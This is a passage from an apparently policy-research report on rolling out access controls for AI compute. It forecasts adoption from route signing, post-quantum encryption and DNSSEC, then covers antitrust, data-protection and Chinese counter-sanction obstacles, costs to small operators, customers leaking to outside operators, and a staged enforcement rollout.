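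A forecast made after the campaign, by contrast, overestimates future growth because it treats the jump as a trend. China holds about 8.9% of the IPv4 addresses in use, and 83% of those now have valid routes, so signing the rest would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the world total.

The background trend and the large decisions are better forecast separately. Coverage outside China, counted by addresses, rose from 58.0% to 63.2% in the year to September 2026, a slightly smaller rise than in the year before. From there, coverage would reach 90% in 5.2 years on a straight line and 7.6 years on a logistic curve. The countries other than China are therefore about as far from 90% as the February forecast suggested the whole world was.

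A forecaster needs a list of the organisations that could make the large decisions. Gouda and colleagues published such a list in October 2025, with China Mobile at the top and TE Data in Egypt and UNINET in Mexico also included. Over the following year, coverage rose from 23% to 99% in Egypt and from 37% to 78% in Mexico. The two companies probably contributed much of this rise, though IPinfo doesn't attribute it. The list was a good guide to which organisations could raise the total, but the data didn't indicate when they would. Gouda and colleagues thought that Chinese organisations had been slow because they lacked incentives from the government or the market, so a change in Chinese government policy would have been a better signal than any adoption curve.

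### The newer record for whole paths

A route record confirms only the network at the end of a path. A newer record, the Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), lists the carriers that a network buys its connections from, so that others can detect an implausible path. ASPA adoption is at the stage where growth rates are most misleading.

The number of networks publishing an ASPA object grew from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 at the end of 2025, or about 0.5% of all networks (APNIC, 2026). *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports 4,136 by 16 November 2026, more than seven times as many and roughly 4% of networks. Sevenfold annual growth cannot continue for two more years, because the share would reach nearly 30% after the first and pass 100% after the second.

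Much of the increase came after the registries added the necessary tools. The European registry made ASPA readily available in 2025, ARIN followed in January 2026, and APNIC did so by July. At November's pace of about 90 a week, the count would only roughly double in a year.

The count is also a poor measure of protection, because it gives every network equal weight. Zhang examined seventy networks that had declared they buy connections from nobody. Fifty-three of them appeared in no path, while seven large carriers each appeared in paths to about four-fifths of the world's address blocks. Nine of the fifteen carriers most often named as suppliers in other networks' records had no record of their own. Few networks check the records yet, according to APNIC (2026), which describes validation as a work in progress.

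### A change made by a few software companies

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it and the website first agree on a secret key. A large enough quantum computer could break the usual way of doing this, so an eavesdropper could record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Post-quantum key exchange replaces the vulnerable step with one that quantum computers are not expected to break.

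Google's Chrome browser first tried post-quantum encryption in July 2016, and Cloudflare turned it on for nearly all its customers' websites in October 2022. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in March 2024, when it protected less than about 2% of traffic, and other browsers followed. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* reports that it covered more than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare by the last week of October 2025. That was 19 months after Chrome made it the default, three years after Cloudflare turned it on, and more than nine years after Chrome's first trial.

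Part of that long preparation was spent dealing with equipment in the middle of networks that broke connections when the first message became too large for a single packet. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would have moved five years earlier without this problem. A rollout that looks quick when measured from its launch may have followed years of testing.

Browser users didn't have to do anything to adopt post-quantum encryption, but website operators who run their own servers often do, and they have been much slower. Among the servers from which Cloudflare fetches its customers' pages, 0.5% supported it in 2023 and 3.7% in October 2025. By September 2026, about 70% of browser traffic but only about 15% of these servers used it, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). GeekRadar notes that the two percentages can't be subtracted, because the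 first counts a busy website many times and the second counts every server once.

The measured adoption rate also depends on what is counted. *Mind the Gap* (2026) followed a fixed set of domains and found that the share using the new method by default rose from 31.26% in July 2025 to nearly half in March 2026. In a scan of individual internet addresses, *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) found the method at 9.11% of those that accept encrypted web connections and at well under 1% of those that accept encrypted email connections.

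*Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) helps explain the differences. It covered 4,665 British organisations and found support for post-quantum TLS at 44.0% of their web endpoints. A single provider ran 69.7% of the endpoints with support, so about 31 of the 44 percentage points reflect one company's decision.

The change is also only half complete. Websites prove their identity with signatures that quantum computers could forge, and the British study found no post-quantum signatures on any organisation's certificate. Here too, one company can change its own deadline, as Cloudflare (2026) did on 3 December when it moved its target for being fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027.

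### A standard that stalled

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into internet addresses. DNSSEC, whose present form dates from 2005, adds signatures that make forged translations detectable. For this to work, the domain's holder must sign its records, and the resolver, the server that looks up names for the user, must check the signatures.

In 2025 resolvers checked signatures for 36% of users' queries, but only 7% of domains were properly signed, according to figures from a post on APNIC's blog cited by CircleID, an internet-industry website. Relatively few companies determine how many queries are checked, because that depends mostly on which resolver an internet provider uses, while signing depends on the holders of hundreds of millions of domains.

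DNSSEC protects a user only when the domain is signed and someone checks the signature. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), a software vendor's analysis of Cloudflare data, found that 9.90% of queries went to signed domains but only 0.573% had a signature that somebody checked from end to end.

DNSSEC has spread much further in some top-level domains than in others. By February 2023, about 60% of Dutch domains were signed, apparently helped by financial incentives, and so were more than half of Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains, according to CircleID (2023). The number of signed .com domains had grown from 1.5 million to about 7 million in three years, but this was still only about 4% of all .com domains.

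Several national registries have automated the transfer of a domain holder's keys, which otherwise have to be copied by hand. The .com registry, which has 159.4 million domains, can't do the same until ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, approves it. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) attributes the delay to small differences between the national registries' methods. Adoption of an AI control could be delayed in the same way if each country's version worked but no two used the same format for ownership evidence.

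### The cases side by side

| Case | Start | Years to 50% | Who had to decide | Means | Does the figure show enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route signing, worldwide | 2012 standard | 12 | Tens of thousands of address holders | Training, free tools, some cloud providers' conditions | No, only published records |
| Route signing, China | April 2026 campaign | Under 0.3 (14 from the standard) | One registry and a few carriers | National campaign | No, only published records |
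| Post-quantum key exchange, browser traffic | March 2024 browser default | 1.6 | A few browser makers and large hosts | Software defaults | Partly: it shows use, but websites still accept the old method |
| Post-quantum key exchange, servers behind Cloudflare | September 2023, when Cloudflare first supported it | Not reached; about 15% after 3 | Each website's operator | Software updates | Partly, for the same reason |
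| DNSSEC, signed domains | 2005 standard | Not reached; 7% after 20 | Holders of hundreds of millions of domains | Persuasion, incentives and automation in some countries | No, resolvers must also check |

Adoption speed varies mostly with the number of parties who have to act. The Chinese carriers and the browser makers each changed a large share of the total with one decision. Post-quantum encryption spread quickly in browsers, which a few companies control, and slowly among websites, where each operator had to update its own server. The five cases in the table can't prove that the number of parties was the cause, because the fast cases also had strong backing and their adopters lost few customers, but the difference between browsers and websites is hard to explain otherwise.

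### A range for AI compute

The largest cloud providers are few, like the browser makers, while the neoclouds and smaller data centres are numerous, like the website operators, so the two groups need separate forecasts. Both forecasts assume that a government or chip supplier has issued a final rule with a real penalty, and that operators have a tested way to apply it.

Six months to two years is a reasonable estimate of how long the few largest providers will take to enforce the controls across nearly all of their capacity. The Chinese campaign suggests a minimum of three or four months, close to the 90 days that the American rule of November 2026 allows for existing services. Six months is more realistic because cloud providers have to trace who owns their customers, question their resellers and end some contracts, while the Chinese carriers only had to publish facts they already knew.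 For comparison, post-quantum encryption took about a year and a half to spread from Chrome to the other main browsers and Apple's devices.

The servers behind Cloudflare are a fairly optimistic model for the long tail. If their support keeps growing as it did between October 2025 and September 2026, it would reach 50% in autumn 2027 on a logistic curve or in mid-2029 on a straight line, four to six years after Cloudflare first supported the method. Caller authentication suggests a similar period even where the law requires it, since only 54.8% of the calls in one vendor's sample arrived signed five years after the main American deadline. Route signing, which was mostly voluntary, took twelve years.

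The two forecasts can be combined by capacity. Hyperscalers bought about 56% of Nvidia's data-centre equipment in the quarter described earlier, and other buyers 44%. Taking those as rough shares of capacity,

share enforced = 0.56 × (share of hyperscaler capacity enforcing) + 0.44 × (share of other capacity enforcing)

If all the hyperscalers enforce the rule and a tenth of the other capacity does, the total is about 60%. To reach 90%, the rest would have to get to (0.90 − 0.56) ÷ 0.44 = 77%. The following estimates assume that capacity in the tail follows the same curves as the servers and routes:

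| Group and target | With a penalty and ready-made tools | Mostly voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud providers, nearly all capacity | 6 months to 2 years | No sound basis for an estimate |
| Long tail, half of capacity | 4 to 6 years | 12 years or more |
| Long tail, 77% of capacity (90% overall) | 5 to 8 years | About 17 years, or never |

The voluntary column assumes the tail behaves like route signing, including its recent growth of about six percentage points a year. DNSSEC is the reason for "or never". The gap between the two columns is much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of curve, so a planner should put more effort into finding out whether a penalty will hold than into refining the arithmetic.

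The tail could also adopt faster than either column suggests. Nearly all neoclouds buy chips designed by Nvidia, whereas website operators use many kinds of server software and have no common supplier that can cut them off. If Nvidia made verified enforcement a condition of every delivery, it might speed adoption among neoclouds as CNNIC's decision did among Chinese carriers. The suppliers' reaction to the November rule shows that deliveries can stop within days, but it takes longer to learn whether the operators who still receive chips are refusing the right customers.

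### When these comparisons would mislead

The estimates are most likely to be wrong in the upper part of the curve. The logistic curve slows near the top because reluctant operators take longer to join. With AI compute, the last holdouts may have a growing reason never to join, because customers refused elsewhere move to them, as in the earlier example. Growth could then stop at 70% or 80% of capacity, so the estimates for 77% of the tail are less reliable than those for half.

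Partial coverage is also less useful for AI compute than for route signing, where a network that signs its addresses gets some protection immediately, regardless of what neighbouring networks do.

Most of the older figures count preparation. Validation lags so far behind signing that a forecast based on signing would be much too early for a control that works only through refusal. Counting legal coverage can also mislead. The November licence rule covered every data centre within its scope on its first day, so it would appear to have been adopted immediately.

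The requirements may also change. A network that has signed its routes mainly has to keep the records up to date, whereas a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP will need revision as chips improve, and every revision could require new checks. But AI capacity is growing quickly, and an operator can build the checks into a new data centre before its first customer arrives. That would speed up adoption as measured by capacity, unless most of the growth goes to operators outside the scheme.

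Adoption can also reverse. Gouda and colleagues found networks that had kept most or all of their addresses signed for months or years and then had almost none signed. Some may have let their certificates expire. A cloud provider that stops refusing customers would leave no such public trace, so the forecast has to use repeated tests of what operators do. An operator that passed last year's test can't count as enforcing this year unless it passes again.

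## Settling legal, commercial and cross-border obstacles

An operator willing to apply an access control may still have legal or commercial reasons not to. Its lawyers will probably ask first whether it may discuss customers with competitors.

### Competition law in the United States

A company may normally refuse a customer for its own reasons. American law is stricter when competitors agree to refuse a customer together, which lawyers call a group boycott. Two old Supreme Court cases show roughly which joint refusals are legal.

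In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had warned one another about contractors who ordered more cement than their jobs needed. They had also shared the names of customers who were behind on payments. The Supreme Court allowed this because the makers were protecting themselves against fraud and each still decided for itself whom to supply. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court held that the agreement was unlawful, and that it would have been unlawful even if copying the designs was also illegal.

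AI developers who warn each other about fraudulent accounts resemble the cement makers that the Supreme Court allowed in 1925 to share information about contractors' fraud. If the developers agreed to cut off every reseller that had served a customer distilling their models, they would come uncomfortably close to the dress designers who boycotted retailers for selling copied designs, which the Court held unlawful in 1941. Courts have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of a joint refusal to deal, but they are less willing when the companies have market power, as a group of the largest cloud providers probably would.

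The risk is much lower where the law already forbids each company to serve the customer. Two data centres that turn away the same unlicensed customer under the November rule are each obeying the law and don't need an agreement to do so. The risk rises when a scheme goes further than the rule, for example by refusing every Chinese-owned company whatever the size of its order.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. As of early December 2026, it is in force only until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress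 to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure on social media companies.

Even when in force, the act covers only part of what an access scheme would share. It does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. It also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. A pattern of requests used to extract a model's protected reasoning probably qualifies as a threat indicator. But a company that orders 715 chips in its own name and pays for them is not a cyber threat in any ordinary sense, so the act does little to help providers of rented compute.

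Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but he wants Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks. He has seen little change among companies that already share information, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Such reluctance could hinder a scheme that would have to recruit cloud providers and resellers.

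Organisers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter covers only the arrangement described in the request, and it doesn't stop a customer who is refused service from suing.

### Competition law in the European Union

European law also restricts agreements between competitors, and collective boycotts are among the hardest to justify. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits that customers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. An agreement to refuse customers because of an American rule would have to meet those conditions, and nobody appears to have tested whether such an agreement on AI would.

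Sharing information is easier under competition law. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a Spanish case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a register through which lenders exchange information about borrowers does not normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another through the register, and all lenders can use it on equal terms.

A register of AI customers could easily meet the last two conditions, but the first is doubtful. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure. Chip rental alone may be less concentrated because of the neoclouds, but organisers would need evidence of this before relying on the Spanish case. They can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on a new question,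 although it doesn't have to give any.

Organisers can reduce the risk on both sides of the Atlantic by putting a neutral body between competitors and limiting what each of them sees:

| Information | Main difficulty | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical signs of an attack | May contain personal data | Send it directly, after removing names |
| Who owns a customer | Identifies individuals | Confirm the parent's location without sending the documents |
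| TPP rented to a customer | Shows a competitor's sales | Report to the neutral body, which warns operators only when the total crosses the threshold |
| A decision to refuse | May look like an invitation to boycott | Share the facts and let each operator decide |
| Prices and future bids | Competitors could use them to coordinate | Do not share |

These precautions make the scheme slower and somewhat weaker. An operator that decides for itself may decide to serve the customer.

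### What to pool and for how long

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people. It normally doesn't cover a company's name or chip total, but it does cover the names of the company's owners and directors, and the details of anyone who rents chips as an individual.

An operator needs a legal basis to share such details. It can't rely on a legal duty to share them unless that duty comes from EU or member state law. It would probably have to show a legitimate interest that isn't outweighed by the interests of the people concerned. The regulation's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which helps with stolen cards and false identities. A lawful customer with a Chinese parent company has committed no fraud, so the operator would have to argue that protecting its own chip supply is a legitimate interest.

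The regulation also limits the data to what is necessary. A second provider needs the customer's registration number, the locations of its head office and ultimate parent, the date of the check and the name of whoever made it. It doesn't need documents such as a director's passport, which the first provider can keep and produce if somebody disputes the finding. A list of suspected fraudsters needs more care, because it may count as data about criminal offences, which private companies can handle only where the law specifically allows it.

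The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping data. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that German credit agencies could not keep a record of a person's discharge from debt for longer than the six months it stayed in the public insolvency register. SCHUFA, the agency in the case, had kept such records for three years. The case is not an exact match, but it suggests that a pooled record should not outlast the reason for keeping it.

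A scheme might therefore delete an unconfirmed suspicion after 30 days and renew an ownership finding only after a fresh check. Each operator would still keep its own evidence for the five years that US export regulations generally require. A European operator would need a lawful way to send personal data to the United States. Allison and Triolo expected customer checks to give privacy campaigners another ground for challenging those transfers.

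### How a refused customer can appeal

Even an accurate check wrongly refuses many customers if few of those it screens are barred. Suppose a group of sellers screens 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are barred. If the check catches 95% of the barred customers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it flags 95 barred customers and about 500 innocent ones. If everyone flagged appealed, about five in six appeals would deserve to succeed.

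Under the GDPR, a person can generally demand human review of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. In another SCHUFA case in 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A shared warning that automatically makes other sellers close an account looks similar, so the body that issues it may also have to provide human review. Only individuals have this right, so a company refused by mistake would have to rely on its contract, competition law or whatever appeal the scheme provides.

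An AI scheme could copy the rules for American credit reporting. A lender that rejects a consumer because of a credit report must tell them which agency supplied it. If the consumer disputes an entry, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete what it can't verify. An AI scheme would need to work faster, because a start-up that loses access to its only model for 30 days may lose its customers.

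A full explanation would also help a distiller avoid detection next time. This hardly matters when an operator refuses a customer over its ownership, since the operator can name the shareholder it objected to and the customer can produce a share register. For suspected distillation, the seller could tell the customer the general reason and show the detailed evidence to an independent reviewer. Because the customer couldn't see all the evidence against it, the seller should have to prove its suspicion, and the account should reopen if the seller can't do so within a few days.

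Appeals also matter to foreign governments. Allison and Triolo thought in 2024 that some would distrust a system in which the US government could make a cloud company cut off their citizens without a clear account of how the decision was made.

### When one state requires a refusal and another forbids it

China now has legal means to punish companies that apply foreign restrictions it considers improper. *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, describes State Council Decree 835, in effect since 13 April 2026. Under the decree, a government department can identify a foreign measure as improper after considering its connection with the conduct it regulates and the harm to China's interests. No organisation or individual may then implement the measure or help to implement it.

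A foreign company that does so may be placed on a "malicious entity list". China can then freeze its assets in the country, bar its staff, restrict its trade and investment, fine it, and stop Chinese organisations from giving it data. The data restriction could make ownership checks harder, because much of the evidence about Chinese parent companies is in China. A Chinese company that suffers losses can also sue for compensation in a Chinese court, with guidance and support from the authorities, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

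China does not appear to have identified the November rule as such a measure yet. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The same day the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

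Reed Smith describes only one blocking order, dated 2 May and based on older legislation. It forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to comply with American sanctions on five companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. An order in the same form about chips would bind a cloud company's Chinese subsidiary, but not a data centre in Malaysia. Decree 835 could apply to the Malaysian data centre because it also allows orders addressed to a particular foreign company.

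An operator facing conflicting demands from the US and China should first work out what it could lose to each. A Malaysian neocloud that runs Nvidia chips and has no assets in China could lose its future chip supply by ignoring US demands. It has much less to lose in China, apart from its Chinese customers. A multinational with offices, staff and sales in China is badly exposed to both countries. Moving its Chinese business into a separate company may not protect it, because Reed Smith notes that China's measures can extend to organisations that a listed company controls or helps to run.

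Next, the operator should look for something both states allow. It could apply for an American licence, or keep the customer by reducing the order to below the threshold. China's 2021 blocking rules also let Chinese companies apply for permission to comply with a foreign measure. None of these is certain to work. The American government may refuse the licence, and a Chinese court could decide that reducing the order also implements the American rule.

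Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) advises companies to review their audits, contracts and public statements. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* recommends planning for a dispute before suspending a service. Both are sensible, but neither removes the legal risk in keeping records. An operator needs records to show the American authorities that it refused a customer because of the rule, and the same records would help that customer win in a Chinese court.

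A European case shows how a court may treat a company in this position. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with Bank Melli Iran's German branch. An EU law forbids companies to comply with those sanctions. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that Telekom could end a contract without giving a reason, but had to prove it wasn't obeying the sanctions if the evidence suggested it was. The German court also had to consider whether forcing Telekom to continue would impose disproportionate costs on it. The EU law applies only to the foreign measures it lists, which don't include the American chip rules, and Chinese courts don't have to follow this reasoning.

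The ban on helping to implement a measure could also apply to the scheme. If China identified the November rule as improper, an operator that warned others about a Chinese customer might be liable even if it had not refused anyone service. Operators with large Chinese businesses may therefore agree to check customers but decline to share what they find. A neutral body in a third country could reduce their legal risk, but it would still need information from them.

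Existing contracts are another obstacle, because a customer with three years left on a lease may claim damages if the operator ends the service early. New contracts can allow the operator to end the service if a change in law makes it unlawful. Such a clause won't help with existing contracts, or when the operator refuses service under a voluntary code.

### Malaysia, Singapore and other host countries

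Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators must comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Malaysia needs American chips for its data centres, but many of the projects also depend on Chinese demand.

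Singapore was more guarded. Its ministries said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, including export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They also promised to act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws, but Singapore has not committed to enforcing the American rule. Its officials are discussing with Washington how the rule will work and how Singapore companies could get "trusted access" to chips.

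Neither government has forbidden its operators to comply, so for now a data centre in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore faces a conflict between Washington and Beijing but not one with its own government. That could change if the rule harms the hosts more than they expect. The hosts had little say in the rule because the Commerce Department imposed it without the usual prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for singling out Singapore, Malaysia and the three other listed countries. Without that evidence, a host can't easily work out how to get off the list.

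Allison and Triolo proposed a multilateral arrangement in which AI developers report to their own governments, which then exchange selected information under agreed criteria. Cloud companies would confirm that a developer had notified its government, without routinely sending details of foreign customers to Washington. This would ease worries about privacy and sovereignty, and each host country could set its operators' duties in its own law.

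However, such agreements take a long time to reach. Allison and Triolo describe how the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment in October 2022 and then struggled to get the Netherlands and Japan to join, because both worried about broken contracts and Chinese retaliation. China would be even harder to include. It might join a system for reporting large training runs, but it has no reason to join one designed to keep its companies from renting chips.

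### What the checks cost small operators

No published figures compare the cost of AI customer checks for small and large operators, so the numbers here are hypothetical. A neocloud that rents out 2,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour, all year round, would earn about $35 million. Two compliance staff, outside lawyers and access to ownership databases might cost it $600,000, or 1.7% of revenue. A large cloud provider renting out 500,000 of the same chips on the same terms would earn $8.76 billion. Even if it spent twenty times as much on checks, the cost would be under 0.14% of revenue.

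Banking shows a similar pattern. *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that compliance made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at American banks with assets under $100 million, compared with 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures cover all banking rules, not only customer checks, and small banks have far more customers than a typical neocloud, so they are better evidence for the direction of the difference in the example than for its size.

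Critics argue that common rules protect the largest companies. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that some called September's White House accord a moat. Chen notes that a laboratory with 40 people can't set up the testing and auditing teams that a company with thousands of engineers can, and that none of the accord's provisions are scaled to company size. According to Allison and Triolo, French AI experts raised a similar objection at the national level in 2024, warning President Macron that American plans for checks on cloud customers could "reinforce American dominance".

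The November rule's exemption for American-owned buyers in the five listed countries gives that second complaint some support. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one plan identical data centres in Johor, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence to receive its chips. The exemption may make enforcement easier for Washington, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

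Rules can restrain dangerous uses without shielding the largest companies from competition. A coalition of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to pass AI safety legislation of this kind, Chen reports. Whether access controls meet that standard depends mostly on their design. Operators could share an ownership-checking service and pay for it in proportion to the capacity they rent out. Customers could carry a certificate from one seller to the next, as described earlier, so that a small operator doesn't have to repeat an expensive investigation.

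Giving small operators cheaper checks, while keeping their duty to report large customers, would be better than exempting them altogether. A full exemption would be simpler, and the November threshold already exempts the smallest operators, but fourteen data centres below that threshold could together fill the order for 10,000 chips.

### Customers who move to operators outside the scheme

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity. Operators in the scheme hold 90 units and all refuse the same customers, who need 2 units in total. The other operators hold 10 units, of which 2 are idle. That is just enough to serve every refused customer, so a scheme covering 90% of capacity denies nobody any compute.

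Idle capacity is not even the real limit. If an outside operator is full, it can replace a lawful customer with a refused one who pays more. The lawful customer can then move to an operator in the scheme, which has room because the refused customer has left. The table shows how much of the refused demand goes unserved, with and without this exchange:

| Capacity in the scheme | Capacity outside | Idle capacity outside (one fifth) | Unserved, using only idle capacity | Unserved, if customers can change places |
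|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

If customers could move freely, the scheme would need to cover more than 98% of capacity before anyone was left without compute. Contracts, stored data and software set up for particular machines make it harder for real customers to move, so the actual result falls between the last two columns.

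The control can still make access more expensive. If outside operators charge refused customers 30% above the usual $2 an hour, 10,000 chips for 30 days cost $18.7 million instead of $14.4 million. A well-funded laboratory would pay that, but a small company might not. Outside operators can keep charging the premium only while they are short of capacity and don't undercut one another.

How long a customer is delayed depends on what it wants to do. The 2 idle units may be scattered among dozens of small data centres, which is inconvenient for training one large model but hardly matters for answering separate questions. A customer that has to find fourteen operators, negotiate with each and copy its data to all of them could easily lose weeks. AI moves fast enough that a delay of weeks may be worth something, though far less than a refusal.

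The most useful effect may be that refused customers become easier to find. Before the control, they use 2% of all capacity. Once they have moved, they use a fifth of the capacity outside the scheme, so an investigator who checks a random chip there is ten times as likely to find one of them as an investigator who checked any chip before the control. Chip suppliers can also watch the orders of operators outside the scheme. This works only if investigators know which operators those are and can get information from them. It would not reveal customers who hide behind new companies inside the scheme.

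Stan reported on 26 November that Asian data centres were seeking American buyers and that rents for Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen about 7% in a month. This suggests some operators are losing Chinese customers faster than they can replace them. But we can't attribute the fall to the rule, because it had been in force for only the last week of that month and Nvidia's own limit on Chinese business came earlier. Average rents also don't show what refused customers pay. If operators outside the scheme buy the chips now being resold, refused customers will have more capacity to rent.

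### Models and chips that no operator controls

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips never deals with an operator that could refuse it service, and the developer can't recall the model. An ordinary server with eight H100s can run many of these models, and it has about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the November threshold.

Privately owned chips also include chips that smugglers have already delivered, chips that Chinese companies design themselves, and chips in data centres that a company built for its own use. Export controls may limit how many more chips a company can buy, but checks on rental customers don't affect the chips it already has. Those checks can limit the extra capacity a company rents when its own is too small, for instance to train a large model or serve millions of users. As privately owned capacity grows and downloadable models improve, fewer customers will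 need an operator's chips or models.

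## Switching the controls on and checking that they work

An operator that has dealt with these obstacles still can't safely start refusing customers right away, because its ownership data will contain errors and nobody will know how many until the check has run on real customers. Networks that introduce route validation face a similar problem, because a faulty record can make them drop legitimate traffic. APNIC advises them to start by only monitoring, then block some invalid routes, and finally block all of them.

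Operators can introduce an AI access control in the same order, except where the law already forbids a sale, as the American rule of November 2026 does for sales without a licence. Once such a law applies to an operator, the operator has to refuse the sale. The stages below cover what a shared scheme adds to the law, such as rules on model access or refusals based on another operator's warning.

### Five stages

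Nobody appears to have run such a rollout across AI operators yet, so the numbers in this table are only starting values:

| Stage | What the operator does | Moves on when | Turns back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Checks everyone, records the result, refuses nobody | 30 days have passed and 99% of checks gave a usable answer | More than 1% of checks fail; it repairs the data or software and starts the 30 days again |
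| Measure | Reviews every would-be refusal and a random sample of approvals | It would wrongly refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 lawful customers | The rate is higher; it changes the rule and observes again |
| New customers | Refuses new accounts and additional orders | 60 days have passed, no forbidden test order got through, and staff reversed every confirmed error within a day | Two wrongful refusals in a week have the same cause; it suspends that part of the check |
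| Existing customers | Gives notice, then reduces or ends service, largest customers first | Every large customer has a decision and no appeal is overdue | Appeals arrive faster than reviewers can decide them; it pauses further refusals |
| Resellers | Requires the same check on resellers' clients | Each reseller passes its test purchases | A reseller fails; the operator stops accepting new clients from it |

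Small operators will have trouble with the measuring stage. If reviewers find no wrongful refusals among 3,000 lawful customers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, because at a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). A neocloud with 200 customers can't show this from its own records, but several small operators could use the same software and rules and pool their results. The random sample of approvals is for finding customers who should have been refused, whom an operator would miss if it reviewed only its refusals.

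The operator should apply the controls to new customers first, because they have no stored data or running work to lose. It should treat an existing customer's request for more capacity like a request from a new customer. Otherwise, customers who are due to be barred will stock up before the controls reach them, as Chinese AI companies tried to do in November. Existing customers should get 30 days' notice, which gives a lawful company time to find a missing ownership document. Suspected distillers should get no notice, because they would use the 30 days to collect the model's answers.

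If resellers are the last to enforce the controls, customers refused by the cloud provider will go to them. Resellers can shorten this gap by starting their own observation period when the provider begins to refuse new customers. They would then be ready to enforce soon after the provider has dealt with its existing customers.

An operator can also stay in the first stage indefinitely. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024), in *RPKI*, note that the FCC and MANRS recommend that networks begin route validation without filtering. They argue that many networks never start filtering. Each stage therefore needs an end date, after which the operator must move on or report to the scheme which condition it failed to meet.

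### How researchers test for enforcement

Anyone can count the networks that have signed their routes, because the signatures are public. Researchers have to infer from outside whether a network rejects invalid routes, since that setting is private. If a network passes invalid routes on to its neighbours, it evidently doesn't reject them. If it passes none on, it may be rejecting them, or its supplier may have dropped them before they reached it.

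Cloudflare tests this more directly by offering the same web content from two address blocks that differ only in that one has an invalid route. If a visitor's browser can load the valid copy but not the invalid one, some network on the way is filtering out invalid routes. APNIC runs a similar test on a much larger scale through scripts in online advertisements. Both tests are limited because they depend on very few invalid blocks.

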